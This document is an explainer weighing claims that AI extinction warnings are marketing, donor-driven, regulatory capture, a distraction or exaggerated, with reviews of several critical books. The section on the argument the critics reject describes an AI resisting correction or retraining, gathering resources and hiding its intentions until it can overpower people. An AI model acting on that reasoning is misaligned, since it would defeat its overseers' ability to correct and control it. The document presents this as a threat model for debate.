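# Claims that AI extinction risk was manufactured or exaggerated: the books, their arguments and the evidence

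## What the critics claim

Some AI researchers and company leaders warn that artificial intelligence poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Critics reply that these warnings are manufactured or exaggerated. Some think AI companies use the fear to sell products or win favourable rules. Others think that a few rich donors paid to make the fear prominent, that it draws attention from damage AI already does, or that the danger is far smaller than claimed. Several widely read books make one or more of these arguments. The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude.

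### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced on X on September 8 that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that, if anything, executives and senior researchers used milder words with the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%, Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He also conceded that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task.

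Researchers call a number like Hubinger's a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected several others. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%, Elon Musk as much as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 25% that things go "really, really badly". The estimates cover different events, since Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years and Amodei's is for a vaguer outcome with no date. Axios added that people in AI labs can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

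Little of this was new, as *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023. Jan Leike's 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI drew 6.1 million views, whereas Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributes this partly to the American public having turned against data centers that year, and partly to an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that gains plausibility because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for either side.

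In The Intercept, Natasha Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) argued that talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid present harms such as biased decisions, worse working conditions, surveillance and energy use. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), called the warnings "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts and spreads a technology's inflated claims. In October, Ball argued in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself had imposed the extinction story and that journalists had barely asked where it came from. Not everyone on the left agreed, and in The Nation, Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

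None of the three critics accuses the researchers of lying. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Ball thinks the technology companies now seem to believe their own myth, and Lennard sets the question of belief aside. The critics object mostly to what the warnings do for the industry, and evidence that the people giving them are sincere does not answer that objection.

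On the right, the charge was cruder. On September 14, Donald Trump posted that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, ABC News, 2026). Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) traced the idea to Trump's allies in Silicon Valley. One of them, the AI adviser David Sacks, had blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. ("Doomers" is the critics' name for people who expect catastrophe from AI.) Trump's version is hard to reconcile with the left's. Seymour thinks fear of AI brings the companies investment, whereas Trump thought the rules their leaders were requesting could bankrupt them, and asked when any industry had ever called for such rules.

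### The argument the critics reject

Suppose engineers train a very capable AI system, and it ends up with a goal slightly different from the one they intended. For almost any goal, the system is more likely to succeed if it has money, computers and influence, and less likely if someone switches it off or retrains it. A system that can work this out has a reason to resist correction, gather resources, and hide its intentions until it can resist successfully. If it is also better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering, people may be unable to stop it, and could lose control permanently or die as a side effect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Many who accept the argument expect the dangerous period to follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work a human can do, because such a system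 could help build its successors.

In Jacobin, Seymour objects to the word "goal". He argues that a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. In his view, researchers ascribe goals to it because doing so helps them predict its output, then slip into treating those goals as real causes that can give rise to further ones. This seems right as a complaint about loose talk of what machines want. It is less clear that it defeats the argument for extinction risk, which needs only a system whose behaviour steers reliably towards some result and around obstacles. A chess program, for example, defends its king without wanting anything. People can investigate whether language models steer like that in the wider world without first deciding whether the models have an inner life.

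### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

The best-known warning came more than three years before Coxon's. On May 30, 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ..."

The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei) signed the extinction statement. So did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Other signatories had no obvious AI product to sell, including the climate writer Bill McKibben, the climate scientist Alan Robock and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction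 Statement Press Release* (2023). The release also called for action on the harms people already feel.

The sentence contains no probability, date or policy. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it and still think Hubinger's figure is ten times too high.

The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) covered suspicions about motives the same day the statement appeared. It cited a March column by Brian Merchant, who had written that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. It also cited the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who found the Center's funding opaque and wondered whether the publicity was connected to AI executives' calls for regulation.

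### Five claims and what would test them

Some critics claim that extinction warnings advertise the power of AI products. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, states their reasoning before attacking it: an AI clever enough to wipe out humanity must be clever enough to run an office. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* adds that companies like Anthropic keep warning and then take in tens of billions of dollars. The strong form of the claim is that companies warn in order to sell. The best evidence for it would be internal plans that treat the warnings as marketing, or warnings that come and go with fundraising. It would count against this form if the same people had said the same things before they had anything to sell, or if people with no stake were equally worried. The weak form, that sincere warnings also happen to sell, is closer to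 what Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. One could test it by checking whether customers and investors pay more after hearing the warnings.

The events of September partly support both sides. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios found people reading it either as fear marketing or as a dreadful blunder. Yet The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the warning could complicate the offering, and Lennard concedes that AI stocks fell. A few days of share prices cannot show whether fear is profitable over several years, and the Associated Press attributed one morning's fall to the prospect of slower construction. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that Coxon gave up his equity to leave, which is good evidence about his own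 motives but very weak evidence about his former employer's.

The donor claim is that the warnings are prominent because a few rich donors paid for them. Much of the suspicion falls on effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and is a major funder of AI risk work. Sacks's phrase about an industrial complex and part of Kantrowitz's question are versions of this claim. Grant records could support it by showing that a handful of donors pay for most of the research and advocacy, and that public attention grew after the money arrived. Prominent warnings from people who never took such money would weaken it, as would concern that predates the grants. Donors who are already persuaded will fund people who agree with them, so the money may explain why the warnings are prominent without explaining why anyone first believed them.

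According to the capture claim, the warnings are meant to win rules that protect established AI companies. A licence that costs millions is a small expense for a large company but may shut out a new one. The Nation made this charge against Altman in an earlier article. He had proposed a system that the magazine said would favour firms with ample resources, while threatening to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over its planned rules. Lobbying records would support the claim if they showed a company backing rules that burden its rivals and resisting rules that bind the company itself. Support for rules that fall mainly on the largest developers would count against it. Trump's question about bankruptcy is also an objection to the capture claim, although he meant it as a criticism of the executives' business sense. The big companies also disagree about the risks. Jensen Huang, whose company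 Nvidia sells the chips, has described the risks as overblown. A critic can fairly answer that a chipmaker would lose from any slowdown, so Huang's opinion matches his interests too.

The distraction claim is that warnings of extinction draw attention and effort away from present harms. It was already common in June 2023. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that argues against the claim, quotes Meredith Whittaker saying that a "ghost story" hijacks attention, Deborah Raji saying that science fiction distracts from tractable problems, and the journal Nature saying that the warnings hinder effective regulation. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that the threat of apocalypse also misdirects political opposition to AI companies. If the distraction claim is right, present harms should get less coverage, funding or legislation when talk of extinction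 rises than they would have otherwise. An experiment could also test whether reading an extinction warning makes people care less about bias or surveillance.

Lennard finds the timing suspicious because the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. But that opposition also complicates her argument, because present harms were evidently getting a good deal of attention. In one survey that Lichtenberg cites, 77% of respondents worried about electricity rate increases. Talk of extinction may still have been a distraction, since present harms might have received even more attention without it, but the two concerns can grow together.

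The exaggeration claim is that the risk is far smaller than people have warned, whatever their motive. Newport makes a version of this claim in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, arguing that real harms are coming but that they are much less frightening than extinction. Evidence that AI systems cannot acquire the necessary abilities, or do not behave as though they had goals, would support the claim. So would a poor record of past predictions, and critics often cite the AI winters, periods when funding and interest fell sharply after the field failed to keep its promises. Systems that did what sceptics had thought impossible, or that worked around their makers' controls, would be evidence against it. All this evidence is indirect, because there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Whether the claim holds also depends on which warning a critic is disputing.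 Showing that Hubinger's 10% is too high would not refute the 2023 sentence, which requires only that the risk be large enough to deserve priority.

### How the claims come apart

The sales, donor and capture claims are about why people issue the warnings and why the warnings get attention. The distraction claim is about the warnings' effects, and the exaggeration claim is about the size of the risk. Critics often combine these claims in one paragraph, and defenders often answer whichever is easiest, but each can be true while another is false.

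If a company's marketing department promoted extinction warnings to impress investors, the sales claim would be true, but the risk might still be 10%, just as a firm selling smoke alarms may advertise fires that really happen. If everyone who signed the 2023 statement was sincere, unpaid and indifferent to regulation, they could still all have been wrong about the risk. The exaggeration claim would then be true and the three claims about motive false. The distraction claim is also separate, because a real danger can take attention away from other real problems, and a false alarm can be ignored so easily that it takes attention away from nothing.

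Alexander calls the hype, distraction and capture stories all clearly false. He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be very stupid ones. The second and third points concern motive. Even if both are right, they don't show whether Hubinger's number is roughly correct, or whether the warnings, honest or not, have drawn attention away from other causes.

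The claims about motive are also partly rival explanations. According to the donor claim, the push came from philanthropists and the movement around them, and according to the sales claim, it came from companies with something to sell. Both could be partly true, but the more of the warnings' prominence is due to grants, the less is due to marketing.

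## Books that say extinction fears sell AI products

Two books argue at length that extinction fears help sell AI. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who once worked on Google's Ethical AI team, wrote *The AI Con* (2025). Cory Doctorow, a science fiction novelist and technology activist, published *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* in June 2026. Bender and Hanna begin with how language models work and how companies describe them, while Doctorow begins with the stock market. All three think extinction warnings help AI companies raise money. They have good evidence that the companies oversell their products, but much less evidence that fear of extinction helps sell them.

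### Bender and Hanna on hype

*The AI Con* opens at a US Senate forum in late 2023, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked everyone present for their p(doom). Answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such estimates "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact" (p. 2). In their view, talk of p(doom) is "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios" (p. 4) while a few companies get rich from other people's creative work, data and labour. They contrast Schumer's question with two arrests that had already happened in Detroit. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched photos of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff to footage of thieves. Police arrested Williams in front of his young daughters, and later arrested Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant (pp. 2–3).

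This is an odd scene to open a book about a con. Schumer raised the question himself, and the attendees included professors such as Bengio and Russell as well as people from OpenAI and Anthropic. Their answers ranged from 0 to 90%, so they don't look much like an agreed sales message.

Bender and Hanna define hype as "the aggrandizement of some person, artifact, technology ..." that you supposedly have to buy or invest in early, or else miss out (p. 8). All technology hype exists to raise sales, but they think AI hype also ties the product to an old fantasy of thinking machines (p. 9). The fantasy can be pleasant, with software taking over the dull parts of life, or frightening, with a machine turning on its makers like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. AI hype depends on the frightening stories too (p. 10), because they make the technology's builders look powerful, "if not godlike" (p.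 4).

This definition fits promises better than threats. A warning that competitors will overtake you if you don't buy a product is a reason to buy it, but a warning that the product may kill everyone is a reason only if you conclude that anything so dangerous must also be very capable and that somebody will make a fortune from it. Investors may well think that way. But Bender and Hanna support the point with *The Matrix*, *Frankenstein* and the legend of the golem, which show that the story is old and popular but not that it leads people to invest.

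Bender and Hanna call "AI" "a marketing term" (p. 5) that covers at least five kinds of automation: making decisions, classifying things, recommending things, transcribing or translating, and generating text and images (pp. 6–7). They argue that selling all of these under one name makes each look cleverer than it is, and that text generators contribute most to this illusion. A language model calculates from its training data which words tend to follow which, and uses this to produce a plausible continuation of whatever the user typed. They describe ChatGPT as "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete". People are used to fluent language coming from someone who means something by it, so they find it hard not to imagine a mind behind the text (p. 7).

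Their main evidence for this is ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It mostly turned users' statements back into questions, as some psychotherapists do. People still thought it understood them, which shocked Weizenbaum so much that he spent the rest of his life criticizing AI (pp. 12–13). The case is good evidence that people see minds where there are none. It is only an analogy for current systems, because users' mistake about a very simple program doesn't show what a very different one can do.

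Chapter 6 (pp. 137–162) applies all this to extinction. It criticizes both the doomers and the "boosters", the critics' name for people who expect AI to bring abundance. Bender and Hanna call them "two sides of the same coin" (p. 138). They argue that both groups believe AI is inevitable, will be autonomous and powerful, and will turn out well if people handle it properly. They quoted the passage again in September 2026 in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney), a reading list for friends and relatives frightened by the latest warnings.

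They reject every part of the shared belief. They argue that what companies now sell as AI neither works for most people on earth nor helps them. They also say that nobody has defined the goal precisely, that no solid evidence shows research is heading towards it, and that automating work on a mass scale would be undesirable anyway. They write that the evidence for the doomers' scenarios is "thin— we'd say even nonexistent" (p. 156).

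The comparison to two sides of a coin fairly describes executives such as Altman and Amodei, who warn about AI while building it, but it poorly describes people who want to stop. Serazio's Fortune article recalls that in March 2023 Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter calling for an immediate moratorium on more powerful systems. People who thought those systems were inevitable would have had little reason to ask for a moratorium.

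The same chapter contains the book's most specific version of the distraction claim. One passage, quoted in *‘The AI Con’ should be required reading on AI fears* (Hughey, 2025), objects to the suggestion that social justice researchers should join forces with AI safety. It argues that they would have to keep defending the validity of their own subjects, and would lose time and money they need for the actual work. Another passage, quoted in *The ouroboros of hype* (Walters, 2025), complains that people who claim to care about humanity's future ought to be working to cut carbon emissions, but that there is instead a rush towards ever larger models that use more energy. One could measure the loss of researchers' time. The complaint about carbon is a charge of hypocrisy, and it applies more to the companies than to everyone who is worried about extinction.

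#### Who gains, and what the examples support

Bender and Hanna use investment figures to show who benefits. Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023. The startup Inflection raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, and Anthropic raised $580 million in one round. In the second quarter of 2024, venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning companies, nearly half of everything they invested (p. 13). Nobody disputes that people had a strong motive to exaggerate what AI could do, but the figures don't show whether investors were impressed by talk of catastrophe or by a demonstration or sales forecast.

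The book's best evidence is its examples of people harmed by oversold software (pp. 15–16). Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". A British algorithm based thousands of students' exam grades partly on how earlier pupils at their schools had done, until protests forced the government to withdraw the grades. The lawyer Steven Schwartz trusted ChatGPT and filed a brief that cited cases nobody could find. A Publishers Weekly review of *The AI Con* also highlights the "driverless" taxis that usually need help from remote drivers, and the film studios that wanted to pay writers a lower rate for "rewriting" AI scripts even when the writers had to replace nearly everything.

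Bender and Hanna conclude that in most of these stories, somebody oversold an automated system, people relied on it, and someone got hurt. That seems right, but the sellers exaggerated the software's competence. Schwartz relied on ChatGPT because he thought its answers were accurate, and there is little reason to think that researchers' warnings about extinction made him trust it more. The cases show that hype does damage and that present harms deserve attention, but not that extinction warnings add to the hype or that the harms would have received more attention without them.

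*The AI Con* mostly makes the sales, distraction and exaggeration claims. It infers the sales claim from commercial interests, although those interests are well documented. For the distraction claim, it gives many examples of harm but few of anyone being distracted from it. For the exaggeration claim, Bender and Hanna rely on their account of language models and use ELIZA as an analogy.

The book's words "con" and "ruse" also imply that someone is lying, though its argument doesn't depend on that. Bender and Hanna allow that some sellers believe their own marketing, and add that "what really matters is that they can sell it that way" (p. 5). In their September reading list, Bender and colleagues describe a subculture in the industry that "fervently believes" it is building a machine god. These passages are close to the weak form of the sales claim, that sincere warnings also happen to sell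 AI products.

#### What reviewers made of *The AI Con*

Favourable reviewers praised the sourcing. Hughey, a professor of counselling at Western Kentucky University, counted 58 pages of notes and found the case hard to refute. He was already sceptical of AI and wondered whether he was just enjoying having his opinion confirmed, but decided he wasn't. Wendy Grossman, reviewing *The AI Con*, credited the authors with asking what else the money might have paid for, a question few others raise. She also liked their conclusion that hype can do harm without being true. Pirli admired the first chapter but thought some readers would find the tone too dismissive.

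*“The AI Con” Con*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, is the harshest review. It concedes that the book is well written and often funny but praises little else. Its best objection is to chapter 6, where Bender and Hanna describe the danger as machines becoming "sentient" enough to form their own interests. People who worry about AI have said many times that their argument doesn't require consciousness, only a system that steers towards some outcome.

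The reviewer also answers the complaint that nobody has defined AI or general intelligence, arguing that people know things without agreeing on a definition of knowledge. The reviewer argues too that people can work on alignment without thinking AI is inevitable, just as they can plan for bioweapons without thinking that someone must build them. Both points seem correct, and they matter because chapter 6 depends heavily on the missing definition and on inevitability. The reviewer adds that the "autocomplete" account covers only the stage at which a model learns to predict text and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model for good results. A book finished in late 2024 was bound to date quickly on this subject, and the reviewer points to AI systems that have since produced new mathematical proofs.

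Bentham's Bulldog is less convincing in arguing that the book contradicts itself by saying that AI is useless and that it takes writers' jobs. A useless AI can still take those jobs if employers don't mind lower quality, or if a salesman has misled them about the quality. Doctorow built much of his own book on the second possibility.

### Doctorow on the bubble

A "centaur", in Doctorow's title, is a person assisted by a machine, and a "reverse centaur" is a person who has to assist one. His example of a reverse centaur is the Amazon delivery driver. Apps score the driver's braking and swerving, and the job exists only because the van cannot drive itself or carry a parcel to the door. Doctorow treats the difference between centaurs and reverse centaurs as central to the debate about AI. His views on extinction, though, follow largely from his views on finance, which Anita Jain sets out in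 her Washington Monthly review.

Doctorow argues that big technology companies have run out of room to grow. Google made $132 billion in profit last year, but it already dominates search and digital advertising. Investors pay more for a company's shares if they expect it to keep growing, and the company can use those expensive shares to buy other firms and pay its staff. It loses this advantage once investors decide that it has matured. The book compares this with General Motors, which Doctorow thinks bought the self-driving car company Cruise partly in the hope that investors would value an old carmaker like a technology firm (p. 190). He also cites Nvidia, which lost $600 billion of its market value in one day in 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a far cheaper chatbot, as The Tyee's *Cory Doctorow Predicts AI Bubble Will Burst* (2026) recounts.

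AI supplies the new growth story, and the story is about wages. In a lecture that Willison (2025) excerpts, Doctorow described the promise to investors as a simple trade: the boss fires you, keeps half your salary, and gives the other half to the AI company. The book shows how such promises become enormous forecasts. Take the 32,000 radiologists in the United States, multiply by an average salary of $360,000, and assume that their employers would pay 80% of that for software to do the job:

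32,000 × $360,000 × 0.8 ≈ $9.2 billion a year

Repeating this calculation for every occupation gives a figure like Morgan Stanley's estimate that AI will be worth $16 trillion. Doctorow objects that the total counts revenue from replacing people whom the software cannot replace.

He thinks the companies' accounting is no better. Microsoft gives OpenAI $10 billion of credit to use its data centers. OpenAI records the credit as investment and spends it at Microsoft, which reports $10 billion of AI revenue. Seven companies that have bet heavily on AI make up 35% of the American stock market, so a collapse would hurt many people who never bought an AI product.

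#### From the bubble to the warnings

Doctorow's argument connects to extinction through what he calls inevitabilism, the claim that AI will transform every company and wipe out categories of office work, and that anyone who holds back will be left behind. Much of this comes from companies that need investors and customers to believe it, though it sounds like a neutral forecast. Salon (2026) took the opposite message from the book, that people should start demanding a say in what happens to AI.

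A warning of extinction can support inevitabilism even when it comes from someone who hates the industry. Anyone who worries that AI will overpower humanity has to assume that it will keep getting more capable, which is what investors in loss-making AI companies hope to hear. In *Kickstarting “The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI”* (2026), a summary of his thesis, Doctorow argues that many seemingly urgent questions about AI are distractions. They assume that AI will spread permanently into every part of society, when in his view the companies have no path to profit. In an April 2026 blog post, *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, he wrote that worrying about what to do if AI becomes intelligent is "at best a distraction and at worst a ...".

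By writing "at best" and "at worst", Doctorow allows that some people worry honestly, and he plainly thinks Bengio is one of them. But the sales pitch he describes works without any mention of extinction. An investor who believes that software can read X-rays as well as a radiologist already has a reason to buy shares. Adding that later versions of the software might kill everyone gives that investor new worries about lawsuits and regulation. Doctorow could reply that investors need stronger stories once chatbots start failing at ordinary jobs, and that talk of godlike machines keeps their hopes up. He may be right, but that is a guess about how investors think, and his accounting examples and market figures are evidence only for the bubble.

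Like Bender and Hanna, he makes the sales, distraction and exaggeration claims. His evidence that AI companies are overvalued comes from company accounts and market prices, which anyone can check. He also draws an analogy with General Motors, and he infers from who stands to benefit that the warnings serve the bubble.

#### Horses, locomotives and Pascal

Doctorow discusses only briefly whether the danger is real. He writes that a conscious being is not a word-guessing program with more words and more computing power, and that adding chips and data will no more produce a superintelligence than a horse will "foal a locomotive" (p. 149). Jain thinks that two of Doctorow's sentences settle the matter, but they mostly restate the conclusion. Whether the locomotive analogy is a good one depends on whether more computing power and training produce the abilities in question, and the only way to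 find out is to look at what the systems do.

The reference to consciousness has the same problem as the "sentient" machines in *The AI Con*, and Doctorow's own April post contains a counterexample. He describes limited liability companies as artificial lifeforms that people built and then lost control of. He writes that they have captured legislatures and courts and endanger the survival of the species. A company is not conscious, though it has conscious people working inside it, which is a real difference from a language model. Still, someone who thinks a company can pursue profit past the point where anybody can stop it should not be very reassured that a language model has no inner life.

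The same post criticizes an argument made by Bengio, with whom Doctorow had just shared a stage in Montreal. Bengio said several times that the mere possibility of superhuman AI made it irresponsible not to take precautions. This reminded Doctorow of Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because you give up little by believing and the possible reward is infinite. Doctorow objects, "how do you know when you've lost?" The industry has already spent more than $1.4 trillion, and no failure seems able to persuade its believers that the technology won't become superhuman.

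That is a good question for people who keep paying for larger models, but Bengio was asking for safeguards, and the $1.4 trillion was not spent on those. Pascal's wager is suspicious mainly because an infinite reward can outweigh any probability, however tiny. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is not tiny, and governments and insurers routinely deal with risks as small as a 1% chance of disaster. For the comparison to work, Doctorow has to show that the probability is close to zero, and for that he has to rely on his analogy of the horse and the locomotive.

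Bengio wants AI that is open, auditable and run for the public, and Doctorow wants the same for software in general. Doctorow ends the post by promising that if they build it together and the "evil god" is still coming afterwards, he will help fight it.

#### The main objection to Doctorow

Doctorow is persuasive about who controls AI, who pays for it and who suffers from it, but he is wrong to treat this as evidence that catastrophic risk is imaginary. Chatbots make mistakes, their makers are overvalued and salesmen exaggerate, but these are facts about current products and companies. The risk depends on how capable later systems become and whether people can control them. A crash would not settle either question. Doctorow himself expects cheap chips, skilled engineers and open models to outlast the bubble and be more useful afterwards.

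Doctorow's account of control could even be a reason to worry more. Companies that must keep their share price up above all else, and that have grown too powerful to regulate, are hard to trust with a dangerous technology. Workers who have become reverse centaurs, hurrying to check more machine output than they can read, are badly placed to notice problems. This doesn't prove that extinction is likely, but someone could accept nearly all of Doctorow's politics and still share Bengio's fear.

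Reviewers mostly praised the economics. The Guardian's review of *The Reverse Centaur's Guide* called it a vivid and entertaining polemic on the subject. Jain thought the book worthwhile but slighter than Doctorow's previous one. She knows this part of the argument well, since she works at the Open Markets Institute and cites its research on how technology companies keep data center debt off their books. Quillette's *The Modern Mythology of AI*, by a former Obama administration official, found language models "incredibly useful, even astonishing", but agreed that they don't think and that they mainly benefit a small group of investors and insiders. Ethics Unwrapped recommended the book as an introduction but noted that it leaves the economic debates unsettled.

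The sharpest disagreement is over jobs. In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, a reply to the lecture behind the book, Miessler argued that most jobs are going away for good and wished Doctorow would apply his intellect to that problem. If Miessler is right, the forecasts Doctorow mocks are less absurd than they seem, and the bubble is less of a swindle.

### A marketing scholar's version

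Serazio, who studies media and culture at Boston College, defends the weak form of the sales claim, that warnings like Coxon's help to sell AI, "intentional or not". Coxon had insisted that his warning was no marketing stunt, and Serazio replies that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising". He accepts that the danger from AI may be real, as may the rewards of a trillion-dollar share offering, and he does not accuse anyone of lying.

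Serazio argues that AI is extremely expensive, its business model is still speculative, and much of the public dislikes it. The investment pays off only if people let AI into most of their working and private lives. In his view, companies with the highest valuations in history therefore have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. Serazio also points out that the 2023 call for a moratorium came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The warnings therefore did not scare investors off, but the timing doesn't show that they attracted any.

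Serazio has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes that include efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. In the ads he describes, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy. He thinks the ads are meant to make an artificial product feel authentic, much as YouTube and Instagram once presented themselves as places for genuine self-expression.

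These ads weaken the idea that fear sells AI to the public, because the companies seem to choose reassurance when they advertise to households. Investors, however, might pay for a powerful technology, while a family wants help writing a letter. If extinction warnings sell anything, they are more likely to sell shares than subscriptions, and television commercials are unlikely to show evidence of that.

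## Books that trace the fears to an ideology or to mistakes about machines

Many clever people think AI may kill everyone. They may be right, but some critics offer other explanations for why they think so. Adam Becker, Timnit Gebru, Émile Torres and Karen Hao trace the fear to beliefs that spread through Silicon Valley. Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Erik Larson, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think it comes from mistakes about what machines can do or how they would gain power. These writers mostly accept that the warnings are sincere rather than a form of advertising.

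### Becker on technological salvation

Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, published *More Everything Forever* in 2025. He writes about effective altruists, rationalists (an online community devoted to reasoning better), and people who expect a "singularity", when technology transforms human life beyond recognition. He told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that he used to think these subcultures "mostly harmless", but grew scared and annoyed when he saw people taking them seriously. According to Kirkus Reviews, he blames groupthink in the technology industry and calls the shared worldview "the ideology of technological salvation".

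Lawfare's review of the book describes these ideas as a mixture of analytic philosophy and science fiction, and their history supports that description. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, popularised the idea of the singularity in 1993. During the 1990s Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of halting AI development, discussed these ideas on a mailing list for "extropians", who hoped that technology would abolish ageing and death. Effective altruists later took up the worry.

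The history doesn't entirely support Becker, though. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to bring the singularity about sooner, and only afterwards concluded that it would probably be fatal. People who follow an ideology uncritically don't usually give up a hope they have built their lives around, as he did.

Becker draws on his training to object to endless growth. Exponential trends always stop. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, cannot continue once the parts are a few atoms wide. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power. By a rough calculation, if that rose by 3% a year, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching the earth in about 300 years, and the sun's entire output in about 1,000. Becker also objects to settling Mars, where "the dirt is made of poison".

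These are good objections to space empires, but they matter much less to the fear of extinction. That fear depends only on AI becoming a good deal more capable than people, not on growth continuing for centuries, and no known physical limit rules out AI at that level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while data centers use many millions of watts.

Becker's doubts about intelligence are more relevant. He questions whether intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing. If each improvement is harder than the last, there may be no intelligence explosion, and people would have more time to notice problems and respond. But slow progress can still end in systems that nobody can control, and measurements are needed to tell whether improvements are getting harder.

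Becker's critics also think he picks weak opponents. A dw2blog review gives "three cheers" to his account of self-righteous moral certainty in these circles, but accuses him of attacking straw men when he turns to superintelligence. The NZ Herald's reviewer, who liked the book, called the whole vision a cynical distraction from climate change and inequality. "Cynical" is hard to reconcile with Becker's own account, in which people have talked themselves into believing the vision.

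### The TESCREAL argument

In a 2024 paper, Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argued that the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI descend from Anglo-American eugenics. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral aims. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, presents the paper's argument as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

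Gebru and Torres trace people, institutions and ideas from one movement to the next and look for attitudes that persisted. Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. TIME summarises the charge as "unsavory links to debunked pseudosciences like eugenics".

Shared ancestry doesn't refute an idea. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were committed eugenicists who helped create modern statistics, and the correlation coefficient works perfectly well. What ancestry can do is reduce the weight of agreement. If a hundred people picked up a belief from the same three books, their agreement adds little to whatever the books contain. This is a reasonable worry about rationalists and effective altruists. It applies much less to Hinton and Bengio, who spent decades building neural networks before they became known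 for warning about them. Alan Turing was also outside the bundle when he said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. (He did cite a novel, Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, so Becker can have the point about science fiction.)

The paper also contains an engineering argument, which Jaiswal (2025) highlights in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a definite use, but AGI has none, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for well-defined tasks instead.

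This argument is stronger than the genealogy, but it doesn't support the claim that extinction risk is exaggerated. Yudkowsky fears a very capable system that nobody can test for safety, and he too wants people not to build it. Gebru and Torres fear the concentration of power and harm to marginalised groups, whereas he fears extinction. But their views on whether anyone should be building AGI are much closer to his than a reader would expect from the acronym TESCREAL.

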